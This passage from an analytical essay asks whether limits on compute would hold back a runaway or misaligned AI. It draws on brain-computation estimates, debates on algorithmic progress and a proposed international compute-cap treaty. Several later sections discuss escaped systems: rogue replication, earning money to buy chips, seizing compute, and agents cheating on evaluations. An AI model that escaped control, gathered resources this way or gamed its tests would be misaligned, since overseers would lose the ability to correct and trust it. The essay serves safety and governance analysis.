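2. People have never been able to use their discoveries to get bigger brains, faster neurons or better neural algorithms. They invented agriculture, science and computers without any of these.

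3. An AI could use its discoveries to improve all three.

4. An AI's abilities should therefore grow much faster than human abilities have.

Yudkowsky calls his comparison of evolutionary steps "incredibly oversimplified", though he reaches roughly the same conclusion in a longer analysis. He also describes the opposing case, where most problems need exponentially more work for each further gain. Suppose 1,000 units of work improve an AI by ln(1,000), or 6.908 units. If the AI adds those units to the original 1,000, the total improvement rises only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

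A shortage of chips weakens the third premise. Bigger artificial brains need more hardware, and so do faster ones once the software is efficient. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI takes off by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing access to far more hardware. An AI that can't get more hardware can improve only through better algorithms, and many of those help only after a long training run. Its improvements would then arrive late, like the delayed neutrons in Fermi's reactor.

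Yudkowsky also treats the growth of our ancestors' brains as evidence that their wiring improved. Brains use a lot of energy, so evolution would have enlarged them only if the extra tissue was useful enough to justify that energy, and better wiring could have made it more useful. This supports the idea that algorithms matter, but it also suggests that better algorithms made it worthwhile to add hardware, which an AI with a fixed number of chips couldn't do.

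### Hanson on accumulated content

Hanson doubted that a few insights could matter so much. He thought a capable mind depends mostly on its content, a huge stock of facts, methods and small tricks. Many people and companies produce this content and learn from each other, so a single AI could add only a small share of it and would struggle to get far ahead of everyone else.

Yudkowsky attributes roughly this position to Hanson, with a k slightly above 1, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the summary. Hanson predicted that AI could eventually make the world economy double in between a month and a year, but he expected this growth to come from the whole economy, not from one machine improving itself in isolation.

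Language models give Hanson some support. They learn from trillions of words that people have written, and in the experiments described earlier, better data helped small models more than better training methods did. Yudkowsky's side can answer that a single general design, the Transformer, learned all this content without anyone programming it in. An isolated AI could also download much of the same content. Hanson's argument therefore gives little reason to think the AI couldn't catch up, but good reason to doubt that it could get far ahead by itself.

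### Byrnes on a simple core of intelligence

Steven Byrnes, the researcher who wrote *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, makes a more recent case for insight. He expects a new kind of AI that learns in much the way the human brain does. In outline, his argument is:

1. People can found companies and invent new sciences with a brain design that evolved for neither. The design must be fairly simple, because about 25,000 genes specify both it and the rest of the body.

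2. Most of the brain's power comes from the cortex, which uses roughly the same learning algorithm throughout. Nobody yet understands this algorithm, and language models don't have it.

3. A computer could do the brain's work with about as much computation as a gaming PC can perform.

4. The algorithm learns by working things out, while language models mostly imitate human text. It would therefore have no reason to stop at human level.

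5. Anyone who discovered it could soon build a superintelligent AI with very little hardware.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave a 75% chance that, after a few years of work on efficiency, a single high-end gaming PC of the time could run an AI as capable as a brilliant person. He has since guessed that one gaming chip could also train such an AI from scratch, though he thinks researchers would use at least about ten H100s to save time. He expects at most about 30 person-years of research between the first impressive results and superintelligence.

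Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm have improved the efficiency of language models less than tenfold since 2018, leaving aside the Transformer itself and the corrected rule for dividing compute. He takes this as weak evidence that researchers usually get close to the limit of a given approach quickly. A new approach might therefore go from its first success to near its limit in a short time. If so, an AI with few chips would have little to gain from refining today's models but possibly a great deal to gain from replacing them.

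However, the AI would first have to find the new algorithm. Byrnes doubts that language models will find it, and expects people to do so with language models as tools. His argument therefore gives limited support to the idea that an escaped language model could improve itself on a few servers. It applies more directly to an AI that already uses the new algorithm or copies it from people who have found it.

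Critics also ask why nobody has found such a powerful algorithm already. Byrnes answers that people sometimes overlook good ideas for a long time, such as wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. But he also says researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars looking for the brain's algorithm, so it isn't a neglected idea. It may still be simple once someone understands it, as some mathematical proofs are, but a short answer can take a very long time to find, just as a 20-character password can.

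### What the brain comparison covers

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the brain's computing power. One was to estimate the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. Another was to take a small part of the brain, such as the retina, estimate the computing power an artificial system needs to do the same job, and scale up to the whole brain.

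Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP a second is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He finds estimates from 1e13 to 1e17 plausible, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 1e21. At 1e15 FLOP a second, a person's brain would use about 1e24 FLOP in 32 years, or about a billion seconds. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 80 years to do the same amount of computation. The table shows the 32-year total for different estimates of the brain's FLOP a second.

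| Brain's speed (FLOP a second) | FLOP in a billion seconds | Time on 8 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 1e22 | 5 weeks | 7 hours |
| 1e15 | 1e24 | 10 years | 1 month |
| 1e17 | 1e26 | 1,000 years | 8 years |
| 1e21 | 1e30 | 10 million years | 80,000 years |

By the central estimate, a human lifetime's learning would take about 80 H100-years of computation, which would cost about $1.4 million to rent at $2 per chip-hour. 1,000 chips could finish it in about a month, and a single eight-chip server in about ten years. Running the finished AI would take less hardware. Two or three H100s could run one copy at human speed, so a server could run about three copies and 1,000 chips about 400.

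These figures assume that the chips have enough memory and can move data fast enough, which may not be true. In the comments under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, a computer engineer assumed 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and one byte per connection. By this count, 17 H100s could do the arithmetic, but storing the 68 terabytes would take about 960 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Another commenter argued that the brain's connections are too sparse for chips designed to multiply large, dense matrices.

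Byrnes replied that software doesn't need to copy the brain neuron by neuron, and that counting connections probably overstates the brain's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000. That would reduce the total to between 68 and 680 gigabytes, which would take anywhere from one chip to slightly more than one server, though nobody can settle the question without knowing the algorithm.

Artificial systems may also do less with each operation than the brain does. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that they would be about 300 times less efficient, give or take a factor of ten. She based this partly on comparisons of other artificial devices with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys. If that penalty applied to learning, 1,000 H100s would take about 25 years to do a lifetime's worth of it.

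### What the brain comparison leaves out

A child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and the lifetime figure doesn't include the computation evolution took to shape it. Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed about 1e41 FLOP. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors* uses the energy available to animals to lower the upper bound to 2e40 FLOP. 1,000 H100s would need more than a quadrillion years to perform that much computation.

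An intelligent researcher wouldn't have to repeat evolution's blind search. It could rule out bad designs by reasoning, learn from neuroscience and build on existing AI. But nobody knows how much of the search this would save. The lifetime figure and the evolutionary upper bound are 16 orders of magnitude apart, and the compute needed to find the algorithm could be almost anywhere between them. It could also be below the lifetime figure if small tests were enough.

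Children also learn by dropping things, asking questions and getting answers from people who want them to learn. An AI on rented servers would have plenty of text and video but few chances to try things in the physical world. To fit 32 years of learning into a month, it would have to run about 400 times as fast as a person, or combine what 400 copies running at human speed had learned. It could use more compute to speed up a simulated world to match, but real people and objects would still respond at their usual speed.

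None of this shows that human-level learning needs a large cluster. The brain is good evidence that some algorithm can achieve it with a modest number of operations. It is much weaker evidence that an AI with modest hardware could find such an algorithm, since discovering an algorithm is a different task from running it.

### How much room is left in software?

The brain probably isn't the most efficient learner possible. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimated that better software could eventually make AI about 1e13 times as efficient. They expected gains of only about 200-fold from better chips of the current kind, and about 1e6-fold from chips close to the physical limit on energy-efficient computing.

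They began with a hypothetical future model, GPT-6, trained with 1e29 FLOP. A human brain uses 1e24 FLOP in a lifetime, so if each operation were equally useful, matching the brain would make training 100,000 times as efficient, or five factors of ten. They allowed for another 4 to 12 factors of ten beyond the brain, partly because people spend only a small fraction of their time on focused study and evolution had to build brains from living cells. The total is 9 to 17 factors of ten, with a midpoint of 13.

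Taken literally, the midpoint means a single server could train the equivalent of that hypothetical GPT-6 in about three seconds. By the rule of six FLOP per weight per token, that much computation could train a network with a billion weights on about a dozen novels. At the low end, training would take the server almost nine hours. Even that is hard to imagine, and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call their work a rough research note and say they have limited confidence in it.

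Still, the limit would have to be far lower than they estimate to rule out large gains on small hardware. Even a million-fold improvement, a thousandth of their low estimate, would let 1,000 chips train that GPT-6 in about three days. But the estimate is only an upper limit on progress, and research could become too difficult long before progress reaches it.

### The record of scale

AI researchers have often tried to build human knowledge into their programs, but simpler methods that used more compute then outperformed them. Chess programs improved mainly by searching faster and deeper, and Go programs by learning from huge numbers of games. The computer scientist Richard Sutton calls this "the bitter lesson".

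A supporter of the insight view can accept all of this, because Sutton's lesson favours general methods over hand-coded expertise, and a brain-like learning algorithm would be a general method. But the winning methods had steadily growing compute, so we can't tell from the record how well they would have done without that growth.

Forecasts that relied on scale have also done well in some ways. Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report from the early 2020s estimated how much compute human-level AI would need by making comparisons with the brain. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with anticipating the importance of scale and the current AI boom, but considers its central forecast of human-level AI in the 2050s no longer plausible. The brain comparisons were a poor guide to dates.

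Several newer network designs, including Mamba and RWKV, perform about as well as the Transformer without clearly beating it. Some critics of Byrnes conclude from this that the choice of design matters little once the design is good enough, and that most further gains come from scale. Others answer that these designs share the same basic approach, so they could share a limit that a different approach would avoid.

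A new algorithm might also look worse than existing ones in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from the Transformer grew with compute. Forethought points out, however, that scale dependence can support arguments both for and against a software intelligence explosion. The problem could be especially severe for a brain-like algorithm, which Byrnes expects to seem almost irrelevant until shortly before it becomes superhuman, because it has to learn everything from scratch.

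Suppose testing each candidate algorithm took a whole human lifetime of learning, or 1e24 FLOP. In a year, 1,000 chips could test 12 algorithms, while one server would need ten years to test one. If a researcher could recognise the right algorithm after 1% of that learning, about four months of life, 1,000 chips could test 1,250 a year and one server could test ten. But a four-month-old baby shows few signs that it could become a scientist, so without a good theory of what to look for, an AI on small hardware might discard the right algorithm.

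### Predicting an experiment without running it

As Fermi's team stacked layers of uranium and graphite, he correctly calculated that the nuclear chain reaction would become self-sustaining between layers 56 and 57. He could predict this because he had a good theory of how neutrons behave and measurements from smaller piles. Yudkowsky points out that nobody understands thinking nearly as well.

AI researchers can sometimes make similar predictions, such as when they use small training runs to predict the loss of a larger model of the same design. But these predictions depend on knowledge of how existing networks behave, and researchers would have no such record for a new kind of learning algorithm.

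Even imperfect predictions would help. Suppose an AI has 16 ideas and compares them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. The best idea has to win four comparisons to be chosen. If the AI guesses at random, it picks the best idea 6% of the time. If it judges each comparison correctly 80% of the time, it picks the best idea 41% of the time, and at 95% accuracy this rises to 81%. These figures assume that its errors are independent. If it misunderstood how learning works, it might instead reject the best idea every time.

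The evidence so far is mixed. In one SIFT experiment, having a model compare agents' code led to a better choice of agent than running a small test, so reasoning can sometimes predict results better than a noisy experiment. But in Prime Intellect's speedruns, the strongest models stood out more for testing their ideas carefully than for having better ones. Neither experiment tested whether a model can predict how well an unfamiliar learning algorithm would work.

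Researchers could test this directly by asking AI systems to predict the results of unpublished experiments from their designs, since a model might remember published results. The experiments should include new algorithms as well as small changes to existing ones. If more capable models kept getting better at predicting the results for new algorithms, thinking could eventually replace many experiments. If their accuracy levelled off close to that of good human researchers, a small AI would still need to run most of its tests.

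### Signs to look for

The clearest evidence for the insight view would be a network trained with 1e22 FLOP or less that learned unfamiliar jobs as quickly as people do. The network could not have learned from a larger model, because the FLOP figure would then leave out the compute used to train that model. A theory of the cortex that worked as a useful program would also be strong evidence, but Byrnes says that current simulations based on such theories are toys.

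Byrnes also thinks language models will never found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. If one did, he would be wrong about the limits of language models. An algorithm that needs much less compute might still exist, but there would be less reason to think that people are missing something essential.

Continued failure to find a brain-like algorithm would also count against the insight view. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a lifetime's worth of brain computation costs $1.4 million, which thousands of organisations can afford, and they have increasingly capable AI systems to help them search. Each year that none of them finds such an algorithm makes it less likely that a misaligned AI with similar hardware and abilities could find one quickly. An AI that reasoned much better than any of them might still succeed, and their failures would be poor evidence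 about its chances.

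## How far would a limit on compute hold back a misaligned system?

Most of the experiments described so far gave people or AI agents a small amount of hardware and a lot of help. A misaligned system outside its makers' control might have similar hardware but would lose most of that help.

In 2024, METR described a threat it called rogue replication, in which AI agents operate without human control, earn money and use it to run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. But each copy is only as capable as the original, so a system could replicate widely without improving itself. METR has since studied "rogue deployments" inside AI companies, which 80,000 Hours discusses in *Landmark new METR report*. A system that achieved such a deployment could use some of the company's chips, so it might not be short of compute.

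### Working without a laboratory

In the earlier experiments, people chose the tasks, wrote the hidden tests and stepped in when agents found ways around the rules. Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers also noticed when agents gave up on ideas too early. A system working without human help could have one copy criticise another's work, but copies of the same model are likely to miss the same mistakes.

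Its hardware might also be unreliable. Suppose a system needs four months of training, loses its chips at random every two months on average, and takes a month to replace them. The run takes about six months if the system saves its progress, but 19 months on average if it has to start again after each loss, because only about one attempt in seven lasts the full four months.

Laboratories also have data that nobody else can download, such as problems written by paid experts and records of how customers use their models. Stolen weights would contain much of what a model had learned from this data but not the data itself, so the system couldn't reuse that data to train a successor.

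Independent tests may be the hardest to replace. Models can be poor judges of their own work, as in the Atari experiments, and 80,000 Hours quotes METR's finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". People at a laboratory can catch the cheating and throw out the result, but a system working alone would have nobody to check it.

A system on its own would not have to serve customers or pause for safety checks, as a laboratory does. Nobody has measured the combined effect of these advantages and the system's handicaps. If missing colleagues, unreliable hardware, missing data and poor tests each cut the pace of research by 30%, research would run at about a quarter of its normal pace. This roughly fourfold slowdown is still smaller than the 32- to 1,000-fold slowdown that the growth equation gives for a system with a thousandth of a laboratory's chips.

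### Would the system want a successor?

Many arguments about AI risk assume that any system able to improve itself would do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Salib (2024) questions this assumption. People worry about building an AI more capable than themselves because its goals might conflict with theirs and they might be unable to stop it. An AI that built a more capable successor would run the same risk.

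The system couldn't remove the risk by training its successor with the same reward its own developers used. In Salib's example, developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to make them by bending metal. It may come to value bending for its own sake. A successor trained with the same reward might find that casting paper clips is more efficient, and come to value casting instead. The successor would make more paper clips, but the original AI would consider it a failure.

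Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation and have seen it in simple systems. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI learned to open chests with keys in a virtual world where chests always outnumbered keys. When the researchers moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although it had only ever been rewarded for opening chests.

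To pass its actual goals on to a successor, a system would have to find them in its own weights, where they may be spread across billions of numbers. People can't yet do this for the models they build. Salib concludes that aligning a successor would be about as hard for AIs as it is for people.

A shortage of chips would make self-improvement even harder. A laboratory can train many versions of a model, test how they behave and discard the bad ones, but a system with 1,000 H100s could train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 at most three times a year.

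Salib argues that what a system does depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning the result. If it can align a successor by the time it can build one, it has no reason to wait. If it recognises the danger first, it will hold back until it has solved alignment.

He expects AIs to recognise the danger before they can advance AI or solve alignment, because most people can understand the danger, while only a few can advance AI and nobody has solved alignment. So he predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs have any say. If alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, people could probably solve it soon too, which would also be good news.

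Salib first posted the paper in 2023. In the experiments described earlier, more recent models trained other models and even themselves when people told them to. This is only weak evidence against his prediction, because those models may not have had lasting goals to protect. They were also following instructions, whereas his prediction is about what an AI would choose to do by itself.

### Why it might go ahead anyway

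Salib's argument applies most strongly to training a successor, which a shortage of chips already makes difficult. Improvements that need less compute pose less risk to the system's goals. Code that produces the same outputs faster doesn't change those goals. A better scaffold doesn't change the weights, though a badly rewritten prompt could still make the system pursue the wrong goal.

Salib doubts that even these methods are completely safe. A mind running much faster would face different choices and might develop different priorities. Copies could also become rivals. If a system wants to bend as much metal as possible itself, a copy with the same goal will compete with it for metal. Large groups, such as companies and governments, also often do things that few of their members want.

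Fine-tuning lies in between. A small adapter changes few numbers, but Morris and colleagues' experiment showed that changing 13 can be enough to alter how a model behaves. The model that fine-tuned itself in Qu and colleagues' experiment lost other skills and had no direct way to notice. A system's goals could change unnoticed in the same way.

In a shorter version of his paper, Salib adds that a system whose goals had changed would try to protect the new ones instead of changing them back. A system could guard against such a change by leaving an unchanged copy of itself in charge while that copy tested each new version. But the copy would need a reliable test for goals, and a more capable version might be able to fool it.

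Some misaligned systems may not try to preserve their goals in a successor. 80,000 Hours suggests that a model might seize extra compute simply because training has rewarded it for doing whatever it takes to make people believe it has solved a problem. Such a model might seek more ability for the task at hand without considering its successor's goals. Systems that don't protect their goals will tend to improve before those that do.

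Competition could also push a cautious system into building a successor that might not share its goals. Suppose a system estimates that it has a 10% chance of achieving its goals without a successor, because laboratories will soon have far more capable AI. It estimates that a successor would have a 40% chance of sharing its goals and, if it did, a 50% chance of achieving them. Building the successor therefore gives the system a 20% chance, twice its chance if it waits. If laboratories halted their work and the chance without a successor rose to 30%, waiting would be the better choice.

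Salib thinks AIs might avoid such a race more easily than people. There might be only a few of them at first, and they might be able to inspect each other's code to check that each was keeping its promise. He also suggests they might interfere with human research to stop people from building something better. But a system with few chips would have little control over laboratories, which could keep building more capable AI whether or not it joined in.

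In a story from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI called Sable becomes dangerous before it has solved its own alignment problem, according to a commenter on the forum post *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively*. So even if Salib is right that a system would hold back from improving itself, it could still do great harm with the abilities it already had. The commenter also says that companies would have their AIs improve themselves anyway.

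*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the book's website, suggests that the obstacle is temporary, because AIs may eventually understand and edit their own weights or design a new kind of AI that is much easier to understand. Either breakthrough might depend more on insight than on compute, in which case a limit on compute would do little to prevent it.

### What a delay is worth

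A limit on compute can give people time, but it helps only if they use that time to find the system, strengthen their defences or learn to align more capable AI. Laboratories could also slow down their own AI development. Forethought lists several ways to do this, including a cap on monthly capability gains and compulsory pauses when models reach certain levels.

A limit on chips sets a minimum length for some rounds of improvement. In Forethought's analysis, progress can approach infinity in a finite time only if the length of each round shrinks towards zero. This can't happen if every round includes a training run of at least four months, however large each improvement is. But a round of scaffold changes may take only hours, so a chip limit does much less to slow it.

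The delay also depends on what others publish. A system that would need years to match one month of a laboratory's progress on its own could stay only a few months behind by downloading new models. Better published training methods also shorten the delay, because they let the system train a more capable model on the same chips.

A system might also use small improvements to earn money and buy more chips. Suppose it starts with eight chips, earns 10% more each week than they cost, and spends the profit on more. It would have 1,000 chips after about a year. Real growth would probably be slower, because the system would have to keep finding profitable work and suppliers. But the example shows that starting with few chips limits a system only while something stops it from getting more.

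### Limiting chips and research together

Some proposals would restrict compute by international agreement. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* mainly proposes banning the development of AI systems with more than an agreed amount of compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, would also restrict algorithmic research in their proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They use "artificial superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task. They published the proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026.

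Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Owners would have to place any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. The table shows the main limits on training and how long 16 H100s would take to reach each one. The times assume the chips run at half their peak 8-bit speed, which is 2.5 times the rate used for the budget at the start.

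| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule in the draft agreement | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1e22 | larger runs need approval and monitoring | 7 days |
| 1e23 | ban on larger runs that further train existing models | 10 weeks |
| 1e24 | ban on all larger runs | 2 years |

The highest limit is below the 3.3e24 FLOP that DeepSeek used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can say in advance how much training would produce a dangerous model. They also wanted to leave room for better algorithms.

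They give three reasons for restricting research as well as chips:

1. Better methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given capability, by about threefold a year in the estimate they use. To keep the same level of protection, the coalition would have to lower its 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three. Eventually it would have to monitor ordinary home computers.

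2. Progress sometimes comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced compute requirements 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another such jump could make the limits obsolete with little warning.

3. A completely different approach to AI might need far less compute, as Byrnes expects of a brain-like algorithm.

Barnett, whose study of past discoveries was discussed earlier, also co-wrote the proposal. He estimates that a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of those discoveries, which supports the case for restricting research. A chip limit alone would leave people free to find many new methods on small clusters and publish them.

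The draft would restrict work on more efficient training, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. It would allow research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because relatively few people can do frontier research. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. They propose interviews, embedded auditors and protection for whistleblowers.

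### Objections to the agreement

A limit of 16 H100s might not stop a system from training a model as capable as Grok 4 if training methods keep improving. At the rate assumed in the table, 16 H100s would need about 1,000 years to repeat Grok 4's training, and 64 would need 250, but this calculation assumes 2025 training methods. By Epoch's estimates, Kimi K2.5 scores about as well as Grok 4 after training with 5.8e24 FLOP. If the compute required kept falling threefold a year, 1e24 FLOP would be enough about 19 months after Kimi K2.5's release, and 16 chips could supply that in two years.

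The limits may be too loose for a system that has already escaped. The fine-tuning run for s1 used about 1e19 FLOP, a thousandth of the amount that would need approval. Each agent in RSI Arena had 1,000 chip-hours, or about 1.4e21 FLOP at the H100's rate, which is also below the threshold. A system with one or two servers could stay within the draft's limits and still use the low-compute methods that have worked best so far.

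The draft is also unclear about scaffolds. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes techniques that don't change a model's weights, such as prompting. But its notes say the research ban should also cover inference algorithms.

Clusters in the modest range are also difficult to police. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think detection may become quite difficult below 100. The agreement would therefore be better at keeping a misaligned system from growing large than at finding one that was still small.

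A ban on research would affect such a system only indirectly. Interviews and legal penalties can deter human researchers, but an escaped AI has already broken the rules and has no job to lose. The ban would help mainly by leaving fewer new methods and models for the system to copy. It would then have to make its own discoveries, which is much harder on a few servers. Laboratories could get part of this benefit without a treaty by publishing less, though others would then find it harder to build on their work, including their safety work.

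Other objections concern the agreement's drawbacks for everyone else. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would deprive people of useful AI capabilities, risk exposing secrets during inspections and create powers that governments could abuse. They describe restricting research as "controversial and normally a bad idea". They think the alternative is worse, because superintelligence could cause human extinction or give a handful of people enormous power. Someone who considers those outcomes very unlikely would probably think the agreement isn't worth its drawbacks.

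Countries outside the agreement might also keep developing AI. MIRI's governance team replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could deter and detect such projects without every country taking part. That might work against a national programme that needs many thousands of chips, but it would work less well against a small group with a new algorithm. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such research would be hard to detect.

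Scher and colleagues designed the agreement to take effect before AI can do much of the work of AI research. A system that can do that work could look for more efficient algorithms while running on permitted chips, and its discoveries could make up for the limits on hardware. Governments would then have to monitor what AI systems were working on as well as what people were training, which would be more intrusive and much harder to verify.

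In August 2025, they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to be a serious problem. Anthropic's staff have since reported productivity gains that, even if overstated, suggest an agreement covering only chips and training would already protect less than it would have in 2025.
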